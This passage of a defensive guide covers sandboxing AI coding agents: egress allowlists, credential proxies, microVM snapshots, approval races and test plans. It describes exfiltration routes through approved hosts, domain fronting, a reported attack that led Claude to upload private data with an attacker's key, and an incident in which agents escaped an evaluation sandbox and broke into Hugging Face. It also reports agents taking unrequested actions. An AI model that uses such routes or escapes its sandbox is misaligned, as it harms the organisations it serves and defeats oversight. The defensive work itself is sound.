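A team should also check how its product handles DNS under each type of policy. On Vercel, a policy that allows address ranges but no domains leaves DNS unrestricted, even if the ranges include only private networks. A developer might reasonably expect a policy limited to private networks to keep all data inside the company.

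### What an encrypted connection reveals

At the level of system calls, installing a package looks much the same as leaking a file. *AgentBouncer* points out that both appear as a connection to some address on the HTTPS port, so it sends all outside traffic through a proxy that can evaluate each request.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt HTTPS can observe the address and port, the hostname the program asked for, and how much data passes in each direction. It can usually also read the server name indication (SNI), which is the hostname sent in the opening of the encrypted connection. It can't read the method, path, credentials or content.

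The program supplies both of those hostnames, and neither proves which website will handle the request. Content delivery networks serve many customers' websites from the same machines, and the server may choose the website from the encrypted `Host` header. The program can therefore name an approved site in the SNI and a different one in the header, a technique called domain fronting.

Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but its firewall doesn't block them by default. Claude Code's built-in proxy has the same limitation, because it checks the requested hostname without inspecting the encrypted traffic.

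A proxy that terminates TLS can compare all the names. Vercel also lets a team overwrite the `Host` header with the approved name, so the request can't reach a different site. Without decryption, the best precaution is to allow only hostnames that serve a single purpose on machines that don't also host other people's sites. In the running task, the credential proxy already compares the names for the three hosts that need a secret.

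### Approved services that accept uploads

Even when the hostname is genuine, it may belong to a service that anyone can join. The Balanced preset in Docker Sandboxes blocks unknown destinations but, from version 0.35.0, allows every host under `blob.core.windows.net`, the domain where each Azure Blob Storage account has its own subdomain. An attacker could open an account there and receive files from the sandbox. A team that needs Azure storage can start from the Locked Down preset, which blocks everything by default, and allow its own account's subdomain along with the other hosts it needs. Adding a rule to the Balanced preset to block the whole domain would also block the team's own subdomain, because Docker's deny rules override its allow rules.

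An attacker can also supply the credential used to upload stolen data. The Register's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data* describes an attack that made Claude write private data into its sandbox and upload it with the attacker's API key. At the time, network access was on by default for individual Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans.

The model provider's API also needs care, because a harness inside the sandbox has to reach it. Houlamy and colleagues note that such an API may offer file storage, which one run could use to leave data for another. It may also offer web search or code execution, which run on the provider's machines, so their traffic bypasses the team's proxy. The researchers send model requests through a separate relay that adds the provider's key and, by default, forwards only requests for the model's output.

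A hostile package may try to send the source code out through hosts that the task needs. Checking the account, method and path of each request blocks many of these attempts.

| Attempt | Allowlist alone | Check that prevents the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Push the code to a stranger's repository on `git.example` | Allowed | Path: only `acme/shop` |
| Publish the code as a package on `packages.example` | Allowed | Method: only `GET` |
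| Hide the code in payment descriptions, using the attacker's test key | Allowed | Account: the proxy replaces the key with the team's own |
| Add a private file to the branch `agent/fix-1842` | Allowed | None |

The payment request has a permitted method and path, so only the account check helps. With that check, the request still goes through, but the code ends up in the team's own test account, where the attacker can't read it. The private file in the last attempt leaves the sandbox, and whether it stays private depends on who can read the branch.

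These checks need a policy that refuses any request no rule allows, and not every product works that way by default. In Vercel's firewall, a rule with conditions on the path and method selects which requests receive a secret, but a request that matches no rule still goes to the approved host with whatever key the code supplied. To block it, the team has to add a final rule that rejects all remaining requests. Docker's policies for organisations refuse any request that no rule allows. A rule can allow part of an API by method, path and query parameters, as Docker's *Organization network access policies* explains.

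OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a simpler restriction in Codex cloud, where a developer can limit the agent to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, the methods that normally only read. This blocks most uploads, but a web address can carry data, and an attacker with an account on an approved service may be able to see the requested addresses. The restriction suits Codex cloud because the service fetches the repository before the agent starts. In the running task, it would break the tests and Git, which fetches code over HTTPS with `POST`.

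Code in a sandbox can also exploit a permitted service's flaws and use its access to other systems. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws this lesson from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left an evaluation sandbox through an approved package proxy and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Any team that runs its own package proxy should follow GitLab's advice to block the administrative and token-refresh functions, which a program that only downloads packages never needs, and to let the proxy contact only the registries it serves. GitLab also suggests alerts for unusual traffic, such as large outgoing transfers or many requests for packages that don't exist. These should stand out because normal proxy traffic is so repetitive.

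### What a strict allowlist costs

OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains may take trial and error, so it offers a preset list of about 70 common ones. But the list includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can open an account. With a longer list, the agent is interrupted less often, but an attacker has more places to send data.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how security restrictions affect agents' work. They tested 12 models, each with a harness, on 89 command-line tasks at three levels of restriction. The first level had no restrictions, and the second removed administrator rights. The third added an allowlist of 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed further privileges.

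The network allowlist alone made only one task impossible, even though the standard solutions to 36 of the tasks needed the network and only nine of the 30 domains they used were on the list. In every other case, an agent could get an equivalent file from a permitted host.

On the 82 tasks that the researchers showed to be possible under the strictest policy, agents succeeded in 72.5% of runs without restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% at the strictest level. Most of the drop came before the allowlist applied. The strictest level added several restrictions at once, including the allowlist, so the study can't isolate the allowlist's effect, but together they lowered the success rate by only another 1.8 percentage points.

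The effect on spending was larger. Under the strictest policy, the average cost per task rose by 16% for the least affected model and by 167% for the most affected. In the two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code because the agent couldn't download them. Blocked network requests were the most common kind of refusal. They occurred in 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, about ten times per affected run.

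Some of those repeated attempts may be avoidable, because the agents didn't know about the policy and a blocked domain returned an unexplained error. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, returns a reason with each refusal so that programs fail at once instead of waiting. A team could also list the permitted hosts in the agent's instructions. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether either measure would reduce the cost.

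Their study also doesn't measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop. The security case for them is that an attacker can use any server to receive data when the network is open, but with a strict allowlist and request rules, the attacker needs a flaw in the controls or a permitted place where they can read what the code writes.

Teams can keep the list short without blocking as much work:

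- *Internal copies.* The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can redirect package requests to the organisation's own mirrors. The sandbox then depends less on outside registries, although some traffic still reaches them.
- *Separate phases.* *Avalon-M1* describes using one policy during set-up and another for the agent. The proxy closes every connection opened under the old policy before the agent's first command. Otherwise, a program started during set-up could keep using an old connection.
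- *Approval.* A Docker policy can allow a destination only after the developer confirms it. Docker remembers the answer, so later requests go through without a question. This reduces interruptions, but one hasty approval can expose the sandbox for a long time.
- *A trial run.* The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can also log what it would refuse without blocking it, which helps a team write the list. The team should do this with harmless code and no secrets, because the sandbox has no protection during the trial.

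NVIDIA favours asking the developer about each new connection, combined with a company-wide blocklist that nobody can override. A narrow allowlist means fewer questions, which reduces the approval fatigue described earlier. For unattended runs, the proxy should refuse unknown hosts.

For the running task, a strict allowlist is worthwhile because the team knows all four hosts before the agent starts. The decision is harder when an agent must research an unfamiliar problem on the open web. The team can run that research in a separate sandbox with no private code or credentials, then pass the notes to the agent that fixes the bug. The notes may contain hidden instructions, so the bug-fixing agent's sandbox still needs its strict allowlist.

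## Combining the controls, testing them and ending a run

The table compares four set-ups that combine the controls differently for the running task. We assume that a hostile package controls everything inside the sandbox. The first three set-ups have an open internet connection, and the last three use a microVM.

| Set-up | Can the code read the secrets? | What can it do with them? | Where can it send data? | What can outlast the run? |
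|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered secrets in a container | Yes | Everything their scopes allow, from any machine | Anywhere | Stolen secrets and source code, changes at remote services and, after a kernel exploit, changes to the host |
| Delivered secrets in a microVM | Yes | Everything their scopes allow, from any machine | Anywhere | Stolen secrets and source code, and changes at remote services |
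| Credential proxy with open egress | No, unless a service returns one | Everything their scopes allow, but only during the run | Anywhere | Stolen source code and changes at remote services |
| Credential proxy with an allowlist and request policy | No, unless a service returns one | Only what the policy permits | The four listed hosts, in requests the policy accepts | The pushed branch and some test payments |

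Replacing the container with a microVM changes only the last column. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scheme for scoring sandboxes, describes a strong virtual machine with raw credentials and an open network as the most common set-up, and calls it "a false sense of security". It gives no figures for how common the set-up is, but the AgentCore flaws described earlier support the criticism.

A strict allowlist alone is not enough to protect secrets that are delivered to the agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes six months in which the company's red team attacked various agents, most connected to a chat service. Egress controls slowed the testers down because they had to do everything through the agent. But the testers could often still get the agent to reveal credentials in its chat replies, which the network rules had to allow.

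### A design for one developer's laptop

The fourth set-up suits the running task. On a laptop, the run would go like this:

1. The developer creates a read token and a write token for `acme/shop` alone, and a registry token that can only download. The credential proxy on the host keeps these and the payment test key in the operating system's protected store. It releases each one only for this sandbox and the right host.
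2. The sandbox software starts a microVM that has its own disk, no secrets and no network connection except a channel to the proxy. The harness runs inside and reaches the model through the proxy.
3. The harness clones the repository and installs the packages with installation scripts switched off. The proxy then stops adding the read and registry tokens.
4. The agent fixes the bug and runs the tests, and the proxy adds the payment test key.
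5. The proxy permits a push to `agent/fix-1842` only. The repository host has its own rule protecting `main`.
6. The developer reviews the branch on the host's website, revokes the task's tokens and deletes the microVM.

Developers who can't run a microVM, or don't want to maintain one, could instead run the whole harness in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, block reads outside the project and keep the same proxy. This seems a reasonable fallback based on Anthropic's ratings, though they are one vendor's judgements. Anthropic rates the runtime's isolation as good, with very low overhead and low complexity. It rates the isolation of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when they are correctly set up, but considers them slower and harder to manage.

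### A design for a service with many customers

Suppose a company offers this bug-fixing agent to thousands of customers. The company can use the same request policy for each task, but it also has to protect customers from one another. Anyone can sign up, so the attacker may be a customer.

Each session therefore needs its own microVM. The host has to limit the session's processor time, memory and disk space, or one customer's runaway program could slow everyone else's work. The service also needs the defences against processor side channels described earlier.

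The service has to control who can give the agent instructions, as the login does on a laptop. NVIDIA's red team found that missing access control was the most common failure. Several agents held one person's credentials but accepted instructions from any authorised user on the internal network. The service should authenticate each customer and exchange their token for one that covers only the current task.

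Anthropic points out that attackers may target the agent's runtime, its proxy or its orchestration layer, which is the software that creates sandboxes and assigns them to sessions. An attacker who controlled the orchestration layer could attach one customer's credentials to another customer's sandbox. Giving each group of customers its own proxy would limit the damage, provided that each proxy can obtain tokens only for its own group.

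Nobody is watching most sessions, so the proxy should block unknown hosts instead of prompting for approval. Podala Narasimha also recommends limits on each session's tool calls and spending, and a circuit breaker that stops the agent after repeated failures or refusals and hands the problem to a person.

The cloud provider affects how much of this the company has to build. According to Podala Narasimha, as of October 2026 Google's Kubernetes service had a managed agent sandbox based on gVisor, and Microsoft's could run each workload in a Kata virtual machine. Amazon's service had no managed equivalent, so customers had to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves. They also needed extra software or a proxy to filter traffic by hostname, because Amazon's built-in network rules couldn't do it.

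Most of this would be unnecessary on a laptop, where one developer owns all the secrets, starts every task and can answer a question when something unexpected happens.

### From creation to deletion

A new sandbox should start with no credentials, and the team should add only those the task needs, as NVIDIA advises. If a service keeps a pool of microVMs ready, they should contain no customer's code or identity until the service assigns them. After a session, the service should delete the microVM instead of returning it to the pool.

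A service can start sessions faster by preparing one microVM, saving its memory as a snapshot and starting each session from a copy. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firecracker could restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds, while booting a microVM for Amazon's Lambda service took about 200 milliseconds.

Saving memory to disk also saves any secrets in it. A secret that a program held for a few seconds may then remain in storage for months.

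The copies start with the same random-number generator state, so two of them can produce the same "random" values. Payment APIs commonly let a client label each request with a unique identifier so a retry doesn't create a second payment. If two copies generate the same identifier, the API may treat one session's payment as a retry of the other's. Encryption can fail more seriously, because some common methods become insecure if a program uses a supposedly unique number twice with the same key.

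Many programs have their own random number generators, so giving each copy's kernel fresh randomness isn't enough. Brooker and colleagues presented two solutions. In one, a program marks the memory that holds its secrets or generator state, and the kernel wipes that memory before the snapshot. If the memory is empty after the restore, the program gets new values. The other solution provides a counter that changes after each restore. Programs refresh their generators when it changes, and the service can wait for them to confirm that they have done so before it sends any work.

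Both depend on support from the software inside the microVM, and an agent may install software that lacks it. It is safer to take the snapshot before any secret arrives, give each copy fresh randomness, and start the harness and other programs only after the restore.

Copies of one snapshot may also have the same memory layout. Operating systems normally randomise this layout to make flaws harder to exploit, so an attacker who learned it in one copy could use it against the others. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) suggests regenerating the snapshot periodically.

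To keep code and secrets from building up in a sandbox, NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance allows either creating a new one for each task or rebuilding it regularly, such as once a week for a virtual machine. With a weekly rebuild, a program planted on the first day could spy on every task for the rest of the week.

Files can carry an attack between sessions even if the team deletes each sandbox. If all sessions share a writable package cache, a hostile package in one session could alter a cached library that the next session would run. NVIDIA's July post advises against mounting anything writable into a path from which programs later run. The team can make the cache read-only and fill it from a separate, trusted job.

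An agent's long-term memory creates a similar risk, because a note saved in one session may contain hidden instructions that affect the next. Podala Narasimha recommends recording where each note came from, keeping each customer's notes separate and saving earlier versions, so that an operator can undo the damage.

*Deletion and revocation.* The order of the last steps matters, because a background process may still be running when the agent finishes.

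1. The proxy stops adding secrets to the sandbox's requests and closes its open connections.
2. The proxy or the developer revokes the task's tokens at the services that issued them.
3. The sandbox software deletes the microVM, its disk, and any snapshots or caches it created.
4. The developer or an automated check tries a revoked token from a trusted machine and confirms that the service refuses it.

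NVIDIA says its OpenShell software can delete a sandbox and purge the credentials as soon as the agent's command exits. The credentials still need to be revoked, because a stolen copy would still work. The payment test key may be harder to revoke after every run, because other tests often share it. If the payment company allows it, the team should create a separate key for the agent.

An operator also needs a quick way to stop a run that goes wrong. Podala Narasimha proposes a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, cuts its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. In his design, the agent can act only through the gateway, so revoking its identity alone stops it from acting, even if its process keeps running. Tokens that the gateway has already obtained may need to be revoked separately.

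### When something changes after approval

Suppose the developer reads `package.json`, sees a harmless test script and approves `npm test`. Before the command starts, a hostile process in the sandbox rewrites the script, so the approved command runs code the developer hasn't seen. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, in which a system checks something and then acts on it after it has changed.

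Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such faults in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office work. They judged that 56 contained a possible fault, because the agent read something in one step and relied on it in a later one.

They tested three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
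- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the plans the agent actually made.
- Combining two tool calls into one cut the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a fault fell from 12% to 8%. These figures count opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks, and the tasks didn't involve coding. The shorter gap would make an attack harder for someone who has to react to the agent, but hostile code already waiting in the sandbox could still act in a few hundredths of a second.

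It is better to make sure the system uses exactly what someone checked. For the test script, the harness can copy the project to a place the agent can't write to, show the developer that copy and run the tests from it. For software images and commits, approving a hash has the same effect. Git also has a built-in check for pushes. Each push includes the commit the branch should currently point to, and the repository host rejects the push if the branch has moved.

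Rashidi describes two related flaws in Claude Code, which asks developers whether they trust a project before working on it. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the developer answered. A later flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious repository send out data, including Anthropic API keys, before the developer confirmed trust. Rashidi groups the first flaw with time-of-check-to-time-of-use faults, though in those something changes after the check, and here the code ran before it. The remedy is similar, since the harness must not load anything from the project until the developer answers.

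Rashidi also argues that researchers should treat tools that change after approval as part of the same problem. The Docker Sandboxes flaw, CVE-2026-136998, fits this description because a kit could change a key's destination long after the developer had approved the kit.

### What the research has compared

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Rashidi surveyed how researchers study the security of the environments in which agents run code. He searched arXiv, where researchers share papers, and the wider web for terms such as "sandbox", "access control" and "coding agent". He then chose further search terms based on the results.

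He included papers from January 2023 onwards about the boundary between an agent and the systems it acts on. He left out work on training models to behave well, defences that only filter text, and broad surveys. He then checked each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract page. That way he found an incorrect claim in a search summary and two titles that appeared to belong to the same work.

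The final 39 papers fell into 17 categories, eight of which contained only one paper. Rashidi identified five gaps:

- Researchers don't compare isolation with access control on a shared benchmark.
- They don't retest their defences against the failures that others have found in real policies. One study in the survey examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were open to evasion, depending on the method.
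- They study time-of-check-to-time-of-use faults and malicious tool descriptions separately.
- They assume that whoever writes the policy makes no mistakes.
- They haven't tested whether access controls stop agents from taking harmless but unrequested actions. In one experiment, Claude Code did this in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what it was authorised to do, and in none when it did.

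Rashidi acknowledges that the search wasn't exhaustive and that he didn't replicate the papers' results, so his claims about what nobody has studied are less certain than his descriptions of individual papers. The fourth gap is especially relevant to the running task, because how well a request policy works depends on the rules the team writes. The literature doesn't yet show which combination of controls works best, so the team has to test its own.

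### A test plan

Each test should pair a request that must succeed with a similar one that must fail. As the vault experiment showed, a sandbox with no working connection would pass every test for leaks.

| Control | Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request policy | Push a test commit to `agent/fix-1842` | Push the same commit to `main` |
| Destination binding | Send a decoy key to test server A, which the binding names | Send the same key to test server B, which it doesn't |
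| Network route | Reach the package registry through the proxy | Reach the registry directly |
| DNS | Have the proxy look up `git.example` | Get a lookup for an unapproved name to the team's own DNS server |
| Files | Read and change a project file | Read a decoy SSH key in the developer's home folder |
| Revocation | Fetch the repository during the run | Fetch it with the same token afterwards |

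Both test servers have to be on the network allowlist. Otherwise, the network rule would block the request to server B, and the team would learn nothing about the binding. For each refusal, the team should also check the logs to confirm which control caused it, since a request can also fail because a server is down.

A fixed script should make these requests from inside the sandbox. If the team asks the agent to try them, the model may refuse, and a broken control would appear to work.

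A decoy secret looks real but gives access to nothing, so leaking one in a test does no harm. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, which describes a layered configuration for coding agents, lists three ways an agent might expose credentials, and testers can place a decoy to check for each one. The agent might read a login file to save the developer a step, follow a hidden instruction to copy cloud credentials, or inherit keys in environment variables.

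After the test, the team should search the sandbox's files, the logs, the model's conversation and any snapshots for the decoys, including base64-encoded copies. It can also leave some decoys in place during real runs. If anyone tries to use one, the team knows something has leaked.

Podala Narasimha proposes another test, in which the team turns off one control to see whether the next one works alone. For example, the team could remove the proxy's branch rule for a test repository and check that the repository host still refuses a push to `main`. He hasn't reported any results from such tests.

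The team should repeat the whole plan after every configuration change, including updates to the harness, proxy, kernel or a third-party kit, and even after adding one host to the allowlist.

### Scoring a set-up

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by George Fahmy, gives teams a common way to describe a sandbox. It divides the controls into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- **0:** There is no enforcement.
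- **1:** The code can get around the control, for example by ignoring a proxy setting.
- **2:** Separate software enforces the control. The code can't bypass it, but an operator can reconfigure it.
- **3:** The kernel enforces the control, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- **4:** The protected resource isn't in the sandbox, or hardware isolates it.

Another score, from 0 to 3, measures how detailed the control is. An on/off setting for network access gets 1, an allowlist gets 2, and rules that examine each request get 3.

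The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, lists common mechanisms with suggested scores. Under its rules, the laptop design would get these strength scores:

| Layer | Control in the laptop design | Strength |
|---|---|---:|
| 1. Compute isolation | A microVM with its own kernel | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | A fixed share of memory, processor and disk | 4 |
| 3. File access | A separate disk with a fresh clone | 4 |
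| 4. Network access | A proxy that the developer can reconfigure | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | A credential proxy outside the sandbox | 4 |
| 6. Permitted actions | The request policy | 2 |
| 7. Logging and audit | A log of requests, but not of commands or file changes | 1 |

The guide then uses fixed thresholds to decide how well a set-up handles seven threats. For example, it counts data theft as addressed if the scores for files, network and credentials are all at least 2. The laptop design meets the thresholds for every threat except malicious packages, which also require a score of 2 for logging. To reach that score, the developer would have to log every command, file operation and tool call, and stream the log outside the microVM.

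The scores help find gaps, but they don't show that a control works. The design gets a passing score on data theft even though hostile code can still put a private file in the pushed branch. A credential proxy gets a 4 whether or not it checks destinations properly. The guide also gives short-lived tokens a 4, which contradicts its own definition of that score because code that receives a token can read it and send it elsewhere.

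*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* also suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This is valid only if the code can't bypass the stronger control. For instance, adding a strict proxy achieves little if the sandbox can still connect to the internet directly.

The project provides a program that tests a sandbox from the inside. A team can run it after each configuration change. If the program finds no secrets, it reports that it can't assess the credential layer, so the team should add decoy secrets first. It also can't detect logging outside the sandbox.

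Fahmy's taxonomy is still at version 1.0 and awaiting community review. It scores a product from Stakpak, and his website features a project from the same company. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that the taxonomy has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation rather than hands-on tests.

The same article criticises the taxonomy for ignoring what happens after a sandbox fails, including how quickly a person finds out and whether anyone can stop the agent or replace its credentials. A team can measure its own response by using a decoy secret without warning the people on duty, then timing how long they take to notice, stop the run and revoke its real tokens.
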